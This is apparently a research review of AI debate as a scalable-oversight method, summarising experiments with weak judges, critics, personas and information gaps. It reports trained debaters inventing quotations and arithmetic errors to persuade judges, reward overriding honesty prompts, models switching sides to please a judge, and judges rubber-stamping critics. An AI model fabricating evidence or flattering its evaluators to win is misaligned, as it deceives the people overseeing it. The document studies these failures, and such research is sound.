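Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, and the runs had similar training curves and peak accuracy. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated, but Alice's accuracy stayed stable.

The limit also restricts honest criticism. In the hospital debate, a critic could easily quote the table on page 31 in 50 words, but might not have room to explain that the report's averages are misleading because they leave out patients who gave up and went home. A critic may only have room to name a subtle error, even though a weaker judge needs it explained.

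Another possible safeguard is to let Alice reply. Kenton and colleagues tested this with a weakened judge, which couldn't reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. When Bob had the last word, he routinely invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and he easily swayed the judge. A rebuttal from Alice made the verdicts more reliable and brought answer accuracy close to the level reached with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal. However, her rebuttals filled up with capital letters and accusations against Bob. In preliminary runs with the ordinary judge, adding a rebuttal showed no advantage.

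Bob's bluffing before the weakened judge closely resembles the critic's behaviour in the Qwen experiment, so a weak judge probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Kenton and colleagues also emphasise that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems. They think this led the researchers to handicap it by restricting the length of its reasoning. The word limits also differed, and neither study varied all these factors separately. Speaking last can't be the whole explanation, because Bob also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main debates.

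### When the reward and the prompt disagree

Kenton and colleagues gave Bob either an "Honest Broker" prompt or an "Incentive-Aligned" prompt, which forbade it to call a solution correct. Bob's reward was the same under both. Early in training, Bob often conceded that Alice was right. By late training it rarely did, and both prompts led to the same adversarial, nitpicking behaviour.

The reward overrode the prompt because debaters get less reward when they concede. Suppose Alice's solution is correct and would win 60% of the votes if Bob quibbled, but 90% if he confirmed it. Confirming it would reduce Bob's reward from 0.4 to 0.1. An instruction to be honest can make concessions more common at the start, but training then makes them rarer because each one gets less reward than a quibble would have.

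The same pressure can also remove dishonesty. In another test, a prompt told Alice to hide a subtle mistake in her solution and give a wrong final answer. She complied at first, and sometimes revealed the plan in her solution. Training then restored her accuracy to about the same peak as with the ordinary prompt, presumably because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win.

With the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues also told Bob to argue for whichever verdict was wrong. Alice's accuracy recovered again, but Bob kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge kept believing him. Training corrected Alice because she lost votes for wrong answers, but Bob's invented errors won votes, so training did not remove them. Kenton and colleagues regard these prompts as a mild test, and leave open whether debate would correct a model that had become dishonest in earlier training.

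They also tried rewarding Bob using the true answers, which must be known in advance. In these runs Alice no longer learned. One version rewarded Bob when he correctly assessed whether Alice's answer was right, and he learned to classify solutions reasonably well. The other rewarded him when the judge reached the correct verdict, so he had to convince the judge, and he improved only slowly. The model could evidently learn to recognise correct solutions, but convincing the judge was harder, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or because it rarely changed its verdict.

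### Does the critic have to be trained?

The research group Arcadia Alignment studied the same question in 2026 without changing any weights. It used *best-of-N selection*, which generates many outputs and keeps the one with the best score. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, then gave a probability J(a, c) that solution a was correct after reading critique c. In the ideal game, the proposer looks for

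max over a of [min over c of J(a, c)]

which is the solution that does best against its most damaging critique. To apply less pressure, the researchers calculated what would happen if each side drew n candidates at random and kept the best. With N candidates ranked from worst (1) to best (N), the candidate of rank k is chosen with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

For N = 50 and n = 10, the best candidate has an 18% chance of selection, compared with 2% if the choice were random.

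The main test used 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Without a critic, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points but lowered it on programming, a clear case of judge hacking. Adding a critic reduced the hacking on programming and proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of random ones made almost no further difference. A rebuttal round helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs, where the proposer gained more from extra space for reasoning.

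According to a follow-up comment on the results, averaging the judge's scores over several critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest critique usually added little. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a less noisy score. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* likewise found that, without training, most of the gain came from the critic's opening stance. In that setting, debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

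Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that training Alice against a critic that didn't learn worked no better than training her alone. The results may differ because best-of-N selection starts afresh with every question, whereas a model in training can learn one trick that works against the same critic on every question. When Kenton and colleagues used a smaller training set, learning to persuade the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did, which fits this explanation. Arcadia Alignment also had too few questions to rule out a small benefit from stronger critics.

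The critic in these experiments was prompted not to concede, so it could not be honest about a correct solution. Even when the solution was wrong, a critique could lead the judge to the right verdict for a bad reason. One programming problem was to find the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network with N arms of length M. The proposer guessed the formula NM(NM + N − 1), which gives 6 for two arms of length one. In one critique, the critic also calculated 6 and found no discrepancy, which left the judge 59% confident in the solution. In another, it calculated 4 and called this a counterexample, which reduced the judge's confidence to zero. The true value is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first endpoint and an average of four more to reach the other. The judge was therefore right to reject the formula, but the critique that persuaded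 it contained an arithmetic error.

### A prover and an estimator that barely learned

The prover–estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues has a prover break a claim into subclaims, to which an estimator assigns probabilities. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models in both roles on questions about long passages. The estimator's reward for each subclaim was

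R = −(y − p)²

where p is its probability, and y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. Larger models supplied the values of y. An estimator that always answers 0.5 scores −0.25 on every subclaim and never risks the −1 that a confident mistake would cost.

In a sample debate after training, the estimator's guesses were close to 0.5 at every level, even though it was given the passage. In the main run, its accuracy fluctuated around 0.6 with no upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

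Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't reliably produce strategies that models can learn, and say that the agents converge on degenerate strategies. The evidence for convergence is weak, because the prover in the main run hardly changed from the model it started as and so seems to have learned almost nothing, good or bad. The models had only one to eight billion parameters, the debates were shallow, and the labels were noisy. The rewards also differed from those in the theory, where the estimator gains exactly what the prover loses and human judgement enters only in the last round.

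Guan and Hou say that their results don't refute the protocol. They propose first testing the labels on subclaims that a program can check. They would then collect subclaims from an untrained prover and train the estimator on the coherent ones until its probabilities are more reliable. Only then would they train the two models together again.

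## What happens when a model is told which side or character to play?

A designer who doesn't train the debaters can still assign each one a side in a prompt. In one system that Motger and colleagues surveyed, a prosecution and a defence argue over whether a news item is fake. Another pairs a faithful evaluator of a summary with an unfaithful one. Such a debate is useful only if both models really argue their sides. In the hospital debate, the model arguing for Hold might concede early or leave out its best evidence. The judge would then hear a full case for extending the evening clinics and an incomplete one against, and might choose Extend for that reason alone.

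### Arguing against a model's own view

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models argue equally well for a side they reject. The researchers asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) 300 moral and opinion questions, such as whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers took its most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its answer, which left 145. "Belief" here means only a stable answer, and Carro and colleagues call their method relatively weak.

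Next, the models chose which side to argue. The prompt gave each model the goal of convincing the judge, and described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief, such as a vindictive person who favours vigilante justice. The models frequently switched to the judge's side in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001 for each), but rarely argued against their beliefs when the prompt didn't describe the judge. Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, and the two OpenAI models in debate.

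Carro and colleagues interpret the switching as *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with others or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. But the prompt told the models to win, and choosing the side a judge already favours is a sensible way to do that. The experiment also can't show whether the tactic works, because the real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and didn't play the character.

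In the simultaneous debates, each pair of models argued both sides of every question. Their results were scored with Elo ratings, a chess system in which a 100-point lead implies winning about 64% of contests. Overall, o3 scored +110.7, Claude +12.9, GPT-4o −35.3 and Gemini −88.3. All four rated higher when they defended their beliefs. In the sequential debates, o3 led Claude by about 100 points overall, but their ratings were nearly level when each defended its own belief. Consultants also won more often when they argued for their beliefs.

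This advantage may come from the judge rather than the debaters. In simultaneous debates, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave 24 verdicts on each question, and on average 84.5% of them favoured the same side, whichever models were arguing. Six pairs of models and 145 questions make 870 match-ups, of which Carro and colleagues report 185 as decisive. If that count covers all six pairs, about 79% were draws, most likely because the same side won regardless of who defended it. If the judge shared the debaters' beliefs on most questions, a debater would win more often with its own belief even if it argued both sides equally well. Nobody measured the judge's beliefs in advance. Some of the questions also had fairly obvious answers, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe.

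Carro and colleagues conclude that their results support the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That seems too strong, because the questions had no ground truth and consultants had the same advantage even without an opponent to refute them.

### Better arguments that lose

The experimenters also had GPT-5-chat compare each model's arguments for and against its belief on the same question. The rater wasn't told what the model believed. It rated the arguments against the model's belief higher for relevance, clarity and use of evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). When asked which argument attacked the opponent less, it picked the one against the model's belief 46.4% of the time, so models were slightly more aggressive when arguing against their beliefs.

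The effect could be small despite these p-values. With 1,740 comparisons (three for each of four models on each of 145 questions), a preference of about 55% is enough for p < 0.0001.

The better arguments may lose more often simply because an unpopular side needs more argument. "Don't take the bribe" requires little support, whereas a debater who defends taking it has to find reasons that the judge doesn't already accept. If so, the debaters were really trying to defend the side they rejected, and lost because the judge disagreed with it. Carro and colleagues also mention that human liars tend to tell longer and more elaborate stories, but they doubt that the comparison carries over to AI.

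The two measurements also differ because GPT-5-chat rated single arguments, while Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whole debates, in which an opponent could expose the flaw in a clear and well-supported argument. An experimenter could separate these explanations by also measuring the judge's beliefs and using questions on which the judge and the debater disagree. If debaters still won more often when arguing for their own beliefs, the judge's opinion couldn't be the reason. Until someone does this, a debater's losses on one side are poor evidence that it wasn't trying.

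### Opponents that don't oppose

The prompts in that experiment forbade the debaters to concede. Looser roles can fail completely. Ricaud and Galushko (2026) found this in *Can AI agents make law?*, where they had models draft constitutions for an imagined community of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, one model played all the characters, including an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian. Half of the sessions also included an adversary called the Hegemon.

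The Hegemon was meant to be an adversary, but it voted for every provision when played by two of the six model families, Mistral and Elephant Alpha. When played by Z-AI, it voted against 94% of them. The Mistral and Elephant Alpha Hegemons had already made cooperative proposals at the start, so the other characters can't have persuaded them to cooperate. The libertarian's votes also varied by model family. It opposed 37% of provisions when played by Gemini, 3% when played by Mistral and none when played by Elephant Alpha.

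Even the Hegemons that did oppose had no measurable effect on the themes of the final texts, because each had a hostile prompt but only one vote, which could not defeat a provision.

Another character seems to have gained influence from its place in the order. A "Global Digital Rights Expert" supplied 36% of the clauses that Ricaud and Galushko could trace to a source, compared with around 15% for each of the other regular characters. They attribute this to its position, since their program loaded the characters in alphabetical order of file name and the expert therefore always proposed first and headed the secretary's list. This is plausible, but the order was the same in all 40 sessions, so the expert may also have contributed more because its speciality suited the task.

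A persona's position can depend on which other personas are in the debate. In *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025), six personas, all played by o3, debated which rule to use to allocate 32 ventilators among 58 patients. In a second debate, a philosopher of duty and a legal adviser replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist. Both panels favoured the same policy, but the four personas who stayed ended the second debate with different positions than they had at the end of the first. Each panel debated only once, so ordinary randomness in o3's output might account for the changes.

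Personas can also make answers less accurate. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 small models in cooperative multi-agent debate. Giving three copies of a model nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on school mathematics, 4.2 on academic questions and 7.3 on commonsense questions. Very different personas lowered it less. All the personas came from a deliberately odd set, including a Zen master who speaks in koans, so an ordinary professional role might reduce accuracy less.

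### Giving up a correct answer

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) looked for sycophancy between debaters in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, using multiple-choice questions with known answers. Copies of Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B answered, read each other's reasoning and could revise their answers over five rounds. The *disagreement collapse rate* is the share of debates that don't end with every model right, counting only debates in which the models disagree and at least one is right.

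On commonsense questions, the rate was 86% for two copies of Llama and 82% for two copies of Qwen. It fell to 41% for both pairs when a judge chose between the answers. These figures overstate how often models give in when there is no judge, because they include debates that ended with one model still right and the other still disagreeing.

A second measure counts how often a model abandons a correct answer during a disagreement. Across the commonsense experiments, it correlated at 0.902 with a sycophancy score from GPT-5-mini, which rated how far each reply merely echoed the others. The correlation is partly circular, because GPT-5-mini's instructions describe sycophancy as changing a response to match others without independent reasoning. A model that switches from a correct answer to its opponent's wrong one will often look as if it did that.

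Yao and colleagues then wrote eight persona prompts, from a "troublemaker" who reasons independently to a "peacemaker" who seeks agreement even if accuracy suffers. Two copies of Qwen scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on the commonsense questions across 45 combinations, and two peacemakers did worst. Chance could explain much of that range, which is about 23 of 1,221 questions. Qwen paired with Llama scored between 79.0% and 82.1%, and two troublemakers did best. The choice of personas mattered more on MMLU Pro, a harder set of academic questions, where this pair's best and worst combinations differed by 5.9 points.

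They recommend mixing agreeable and contrary personas, though the evidence against pairing two peacemakers is stronger than the evidence for any particular mix. On the commonsense questions, Qwen alone scored 85.5%, higher than any of these combinations.

### Partisans who drift

A model can also start in character and move away from it. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues simulated debates between American partisans using models that are now very old, mainly GPT-3.5. The agents were a Republican, a Democrat and a default agent whose entire persona was "You are an American". After each round, they privately rated the seriousness of a problem, such as gun violence, from 0 to 10. The default agent's ratings stayed nearly constant, and the partisans' ratings moved towards them even when the default agent took no part in the debate. Two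 Republicans debating each other also became more moderate, whereas like-minded people usually become more extreme when they discuss an issue together.

To test whether the model's own leaning was responsible, Taubenfeld and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 answers written in a partisan voice and reran the debates with the original personas. After Republican training, all the agents shifted in a Republican direction. On racism, the default agent's final rating fell from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 0.4, depending on the training method. So the underlying model's leaning affected the agents despite their personas. But the ratings were private, so we can't tell from them whether the Republicans' arguments became any weaker, which is what would matter to a judge.

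Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, had a model score the public statements instead. They first interviewed the personas with 21 political questions. With every model, Republican personas with detailed backgrounds gave answers that matched their role at least 89% of the time. But in the debates, Republicans moved towards Democratic positions, and neutral agents were closer to the Democrats. A persona can therefore answer in character in an interview and still shift its position in a debate. On some topics, two agents from the same party reinforced each other's views, contrary to the earlier result.

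The Republican agents shifted especially far when they learned that the debate was ending. Bandaru and colleagues suggest that asking for a final commitment brings out the model's original leaning. However, the agents were also supposed to reflect any shift in opinion in their closing statements, which may have encouraged them to report one.

More recent models show a similar but weaker tendency. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 different facts about a contested issue and an initial "yes" or "no". Human annotators found that the agents expressed the assigned stance 98% of the time. After three rounds, 59% to 76% of majority answers matched the answer that the same model gave on its own. If the two were unrelated and answers were evenly split between "yes" and "no", they would match half the time.

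A "stubborn" persona kept the agents' positions further apart but didn't reliably help them retain facts. With ordinary prompts, between 22% and 72% of the important facts were missing from the agents' final statements. A fact counted as missing if no agent repeated it in that round, even if one had mentioned it earlier. This counting rule can't explain the whole loss, because on news topics GPT-4.1 lost only 19% of the important facts after three rounds without interaction, compared with 68% in a full discussion. Two debaters can therefore keep disagreeing while giving the judge less and less of the evidence for either side.

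All three simulations allowed agents to change their minds. In a debate that forbids concessions, the same pull towards the model's own view might instead weaken its case for a side it disagrees with.

### Should the models try to win or to agree?

Changing sides is a fault in an advocate but may be useful when the aim is to find the correct answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared arguing for an assigned side with trying to find the correct answer. It used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models had given different answers, exactly one of them right. After up to five turns of discussion, a much weaker model, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma 3 4B, gave the verdict.

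In the debate, each model had to defend its original answer throughout. In *disagreement resolution*, the two models worked together to find the *crux*, the premise or step that caused their disagreement. After each exchange, a model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. In a third method, *double consultancy*, each model argued without seeing the other's arguments, and the judge saw both sides.

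| Models | Better model's own answers | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Average | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

The judges were right only 19.6% of the time without help. Disagreement resolution beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations of models, judge and dataset, and in eight of those the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. Debate did no better than choosing between the two answers at random, which would be right 50% of the time.

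Most of the improvement came from one pair. With GPT-4o and Claude, double consultancy did better than either kind of discussion. On average, disagreement resolution also did slightly worse than always accepting the better model's original answer, although a developer might not know which model was better.

The judge contributed little to the success of disagreement resolution. The models agreed on an answer in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the shared answer 605 times out of 607. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an *agreement trap*. When GPT-4o and Claude discussed questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three datasets, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were right only 38.6% of the time. Since it almost always accepted the shared answer, about three in five of these discussions must have ended in a trap.

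The advantage also depended on a weak judge. With GPT-4o and Claude as the discussing models, disagreement resolution scored 6.3 points higher than debate with the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower with stronger ones. A stronger judge can presumably extract more information from a defense of the rejected answer.

An instruction to resolve a disagreement differs from the peacemaker prompt because it asks for a reason to change sides. But this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction, since only the cooperating models could change their answers. A debate in which models try to win but may switch sides would help to separate the effect of the instruction from that of being free to switch. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they didn't train the models. A cooperative prompt might stop working if models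 were rewarded for winning. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic stopped conceding regardless of its prompt.

### Checking that both sides tried

Equal win rates are weak evidence of equal effort, just as they are weak evidence of a fair debate. Quality ratings can't settle whether effort was equal either, because the models in Carro and colleagues' experiment received higher ratings when they argued for the side they rejected.

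A better check starts before the debate, when the designer can ask the debater model and the judge the same question several times, in different words and without assigning a side, to learn which side each favours. Every model should then argue both sides, with the speaking order rotated. A reader who doesn't know the assignments can try to identify each debater's side from its opening statement and again from its last. Checking the opening statements would have caught the cooperative Hegemons, and checking the last ones would catch a debater that drifts from its assigned side.

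It is harder to detect a debater that stays on its side but leaves out its best points. Suppose the hospital report contains ten facts in favour of extending the clinics and ten against, and the stronger evidence supports Extend. We write a second version in which the stronger evidence supports Hold. The same model argues both sides of both versions, and we count the supporting facts it uses:

| Invented averages, out of ten | Report favours Extend | Report favours Hold |
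|---|---|---|
| Facts used for Extend | 8 | 7 |
| Facts used for Hold | 5 | 6 |

The model uses one more fact for each side when that side has the stronger evidence, which is reasonable. But it uses an average of 7.5 facts for Extend and only 5.5 for Hold. Each side had the stronger evidence once, so this difference suggests that the model argues less fully for Hold.

The count has limits, since a good advocate may leave out minor facts and a poor one may list everything without explaining it. So the designer can also have a second debater, perhaps a model with the opposite leaning, replace the first on each side in turn. A debater that is better overall should improve the results of both sides, so if the second one helps Hold much more than Extend, the original model was probably giving Hold a weaker defence than it could have had.

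## How does it matter who is given which information?

A debater may leave out a strong point simply because it never saw the evidence. In the hospital debate, the defender of summary B can cite the table on page 31 only if its copy of the report includes page 31. If both debaters have the table and the judge doesn't, one of them has a reason to show it. If only the defender of summary A has it, nobody does. So a gap between the debaters and the judge has different effects from a gap between one debater and the other. (Debaters can also know things about the judge, as when the models in Carro and colleagues' experiment switched to its side.)

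### Debaters who have read more than the judge

The first experiments with human judges found no benefit from opposing arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. They hired 14 experienced writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters, with one to three snippets from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story and the other material.

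The workers were more accurate with the story and the snippets (72% to 74%) than with the story alone (63% to 70%), but also showing them the arguments did not help (68% to 72%). The figures are ranges because accuracy varied with how the experimenters had selected the wrong answer.

Each writer had worked independently, so neither argument replied to the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. The judges were the 16 most accurate people from a pilot, and they had up to five minutes per judgement. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and snippets, 72.8% with arguments as well, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant.

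In both experiments the judges could consult the story, and the comparison group had the writers' snippets. The results therefore show that arguments added nothing for people who already had the evidence, at least on these questions and under time pressure.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judges never saw the story. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of certified quotations. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was

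S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge continued the debate. A judge who stays at 50% scores −1, while one who is 90% sure of the correct answer scores −0.15, before the charge for extra rounds. The charge discouraged judges from prolonging the debate until they had seen most of the story.

These judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04), although the average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the consultancies started months later with a somewhat different group of debaters. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy.

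The mistakes suggest that an informed opponent helped by supplying evidence the judge would otherwise have missed. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had not made good use of the key evidence. GPT-4 was a weaker opponent because it quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did and often repeated quotations. As a consultant, it was also less convincing when it defended the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 60% when the consultant was a person.

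Khan and colleagues used stronger models, mainly GPT-4-Turbo, and a tool that marked verified quotations. The table compares the experiments and gives judges' accuracy with no arguments, one consultant or two debaters.

| Experiment | What the judge could see of the text | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Whole story for a limited time, plus snippets | 74.8% | not tested | 72.2% |
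| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters | Quotations | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, GPT-4 debaters | Quotations | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | Quotations | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The column without arguments matters because a judge may know or guess the answer before the debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* addresses this problem by measuring prior beliefs. Khan and colleagues' model judge was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the whole story. Debate therefore closed about 62% of the gap between the judge's accuracy without arguments and its accuracy with the whole story, while consultancy closed about 13%.

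Access to quotations can't be the whole explanation, because consultants could also quote the story and were allowed as many words as two debaters combined. Khan and colleagues also found that selecting more persuasive arguments raised the judge's accuracy in debates but lowered it in consultancies. A persuasive consultant with the wrong answer can quote misleading passages without an opponent to challenge them.

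### When the judge can see everything

If debate helps mainly by giving the judge evidence it can't otherwise see, it should help less when the judge can already see everything. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this with nine sets of questions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were several models of equal or lower ability. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same material as the debaters.

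Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. It clearly beat a judge answering alone only when the article was hidden from the judge, and even then it did not beat a judge that could read the article. On the other tasks, its advantage over a judge answering alone was small or absent. Consultancy is also easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because half of the consultants had to defend a wrong answer.

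They then let the model choose which answer to defend. A lone consultant convinced the judge equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. With an opponent, the judge accepted right choices slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often. An opponent can thus reduce the damage from a model's mistakes even when the judge would be at least as accurate alone. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges were at a disadvantage because models get more practice at answering questions than at judging debates.

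*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* identifies when a critic helps a judge that has all the material. In its experiments on programming problems and visual puzzles, the critic may agree with the proposer, and the judge is a smaller model from the same family. In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?*

They measured performance by *macro-F1*, which averages a score for correct solutions and a score for wrong ones. Each score is

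F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For correct solutions, the precision P is the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right, and the recall R is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. The score for wrong solutions is calculated the same way. In the table, the first model in each pair is both proposer and critic, and the second is the judge.

| Task | Models | Solution only | Solution and defence | Solution and critique | Full debate |
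|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
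| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Rebuttals made little difference. In mathematics, for example, the larger Qwen pair scored 0.709 with the critique alone and 0.690 with the full debate. Dropping the rebuttals changed the score by less than 0.02 in seven of the eight rows and improved it by 0.05 in the other.

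Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as successes because full debate beat the proposer's one-sided defence. Debate compares less favourably with showing the judge the solution alone: it gained 15 to 19 points in three rows and 5 points for the larger Qwen pair in mathematics, but nothing for gpt-oss in mathematics. In all three mathematics rows, the judge did 7 to 11 points worse after hearing the proposer's defence than after seeing only the solution, so part of debate's apparent gain comes from the defence lowering the baseline.

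### Does the judge check the critic or copy it?

Even a critic that is better than the judge at recognising correct solutions helps only if the judge checks its claims, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The researchers reviewed transcripts for signs of checking, such as the judge working through the problem itself. In the three pairings that gained from debate on programming and puzzles, the judge showed these signs in 91% to 100% of the reviewed debates. In the gpt-oss pairing, the rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, as the judge began to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

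But these rates cover only verdicts that turned out to be right, so they can't show whether a judge checks a critic that is misleading it. Other figures suggest that it often doesn't. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The critic tends to be wrong on harder problems, which would lower the judge's recall anyway. Even so, Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably rubber-stamping the critic much of the time, despite instructions to verify the solution itself.

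A commenter on their results questioned both the metric and the format. Macro-F1 gives a higher score to a judge that divides its verdicts evenly. Suppose half of all solutions are correct and a judge decides at random. It is right half the time however many it approves, but its macro-F1 is 0.50 if it approves half of them and about 0.40 if it approves 90%. Judges tend to approve more solutions after hearing only the proposer, so the metric could make debate look better than it is.

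Elasky and colleagues replied that accuracy has the opposite problem, because it rewards a judge for approving everything when most solutions are correct. They also calculated that differences in approval rate would explain only about one point of the larger Qwen pair's 14-point macro-F1 gain on programming. In accuracy, that pair gained 7.6 points, the two puzzle pairings gained about 11 each, and the two successful mathematics pairings gained 2.5 and 5.0. The improvement over a one-sided defence is therefore real on these tasks, but usually smaller than macro-F1 suggests.

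The commenter's objection to the format is harder to answer. They called the procedure a "scaffolded grader" instead of an adversarial debate, because the critic may agree with the proposer and nobody assigns it a side. Elasky and colleagues accept that it isn't adversarial, and plan to train models under both this scheme and a zero-sum one. Their experiments show that a weak judge benefits from a better-informed second opinion, but not that it could resist a critic trying to mislead it. Recall dropped when the critic was honestly mistaken, which suggests the judge might not resist a deliberately misleading one.

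The same approach has also given negative results. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and that showing the judge only the models' answers did at least as well as either. When both participants were wrong, the judge tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) also examines where debate without a fixed argument structure stops helping.

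### When only one debater has the evidence

In all the debates described so far, both debaters had the same material. Economists have studied what happens when they don't. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, consider parties who can withhold facts but can't lie about them. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows what a party has information about, and what it wants, can assume that anything it withholds is as unfavorable to it as possible. The party then does no better by staying silent than by revealing the worst possible fact, so it will reveal what it has even without an opponent.

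A naive decision-maker takes each statement at face value and infers nothing from silence, so it needs competition between the parties. It will still reach the right decision if, for every wrong decision, some fully informed party would prefer the right one. In a zero-sum debate with two possible answers, one debater always wants the right answer to win, but the condition fails if that debater doesn't have the evidence.

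Suppose we run 100 debates about the two hospital summaries. In 50 of them, waiting times fell at all six hospitals, so summary A is right. In the other 50, they fell at only four, so summary B is right. The table on page 31 shows which summary is right, and the misleading sentence on page 2 is the same in every version. The naive judge believes that sentence and picks A unless somebody shows it a table that supports B. The sceptical judge knows which debater might have the table and counts silence against that debater.

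| Who has the table (invented example) | Naive judge: correct verdicts | Sceptical judge: correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Both debaters | 100 | 100 |
| Only the defender of B | 100 | 100 |
| Only the defender of A | 50 | 100 |
| The defender of A in 60 debates, nobody in 40 | 50 | 80 |

When only the defender of A has the table, it shows the table in the 50 debates where A is right and withholds it in the rest. The naive judge picks A every time. The sceptical judge takes a missing table to mean that A is wrong, so it always picks the right answer.

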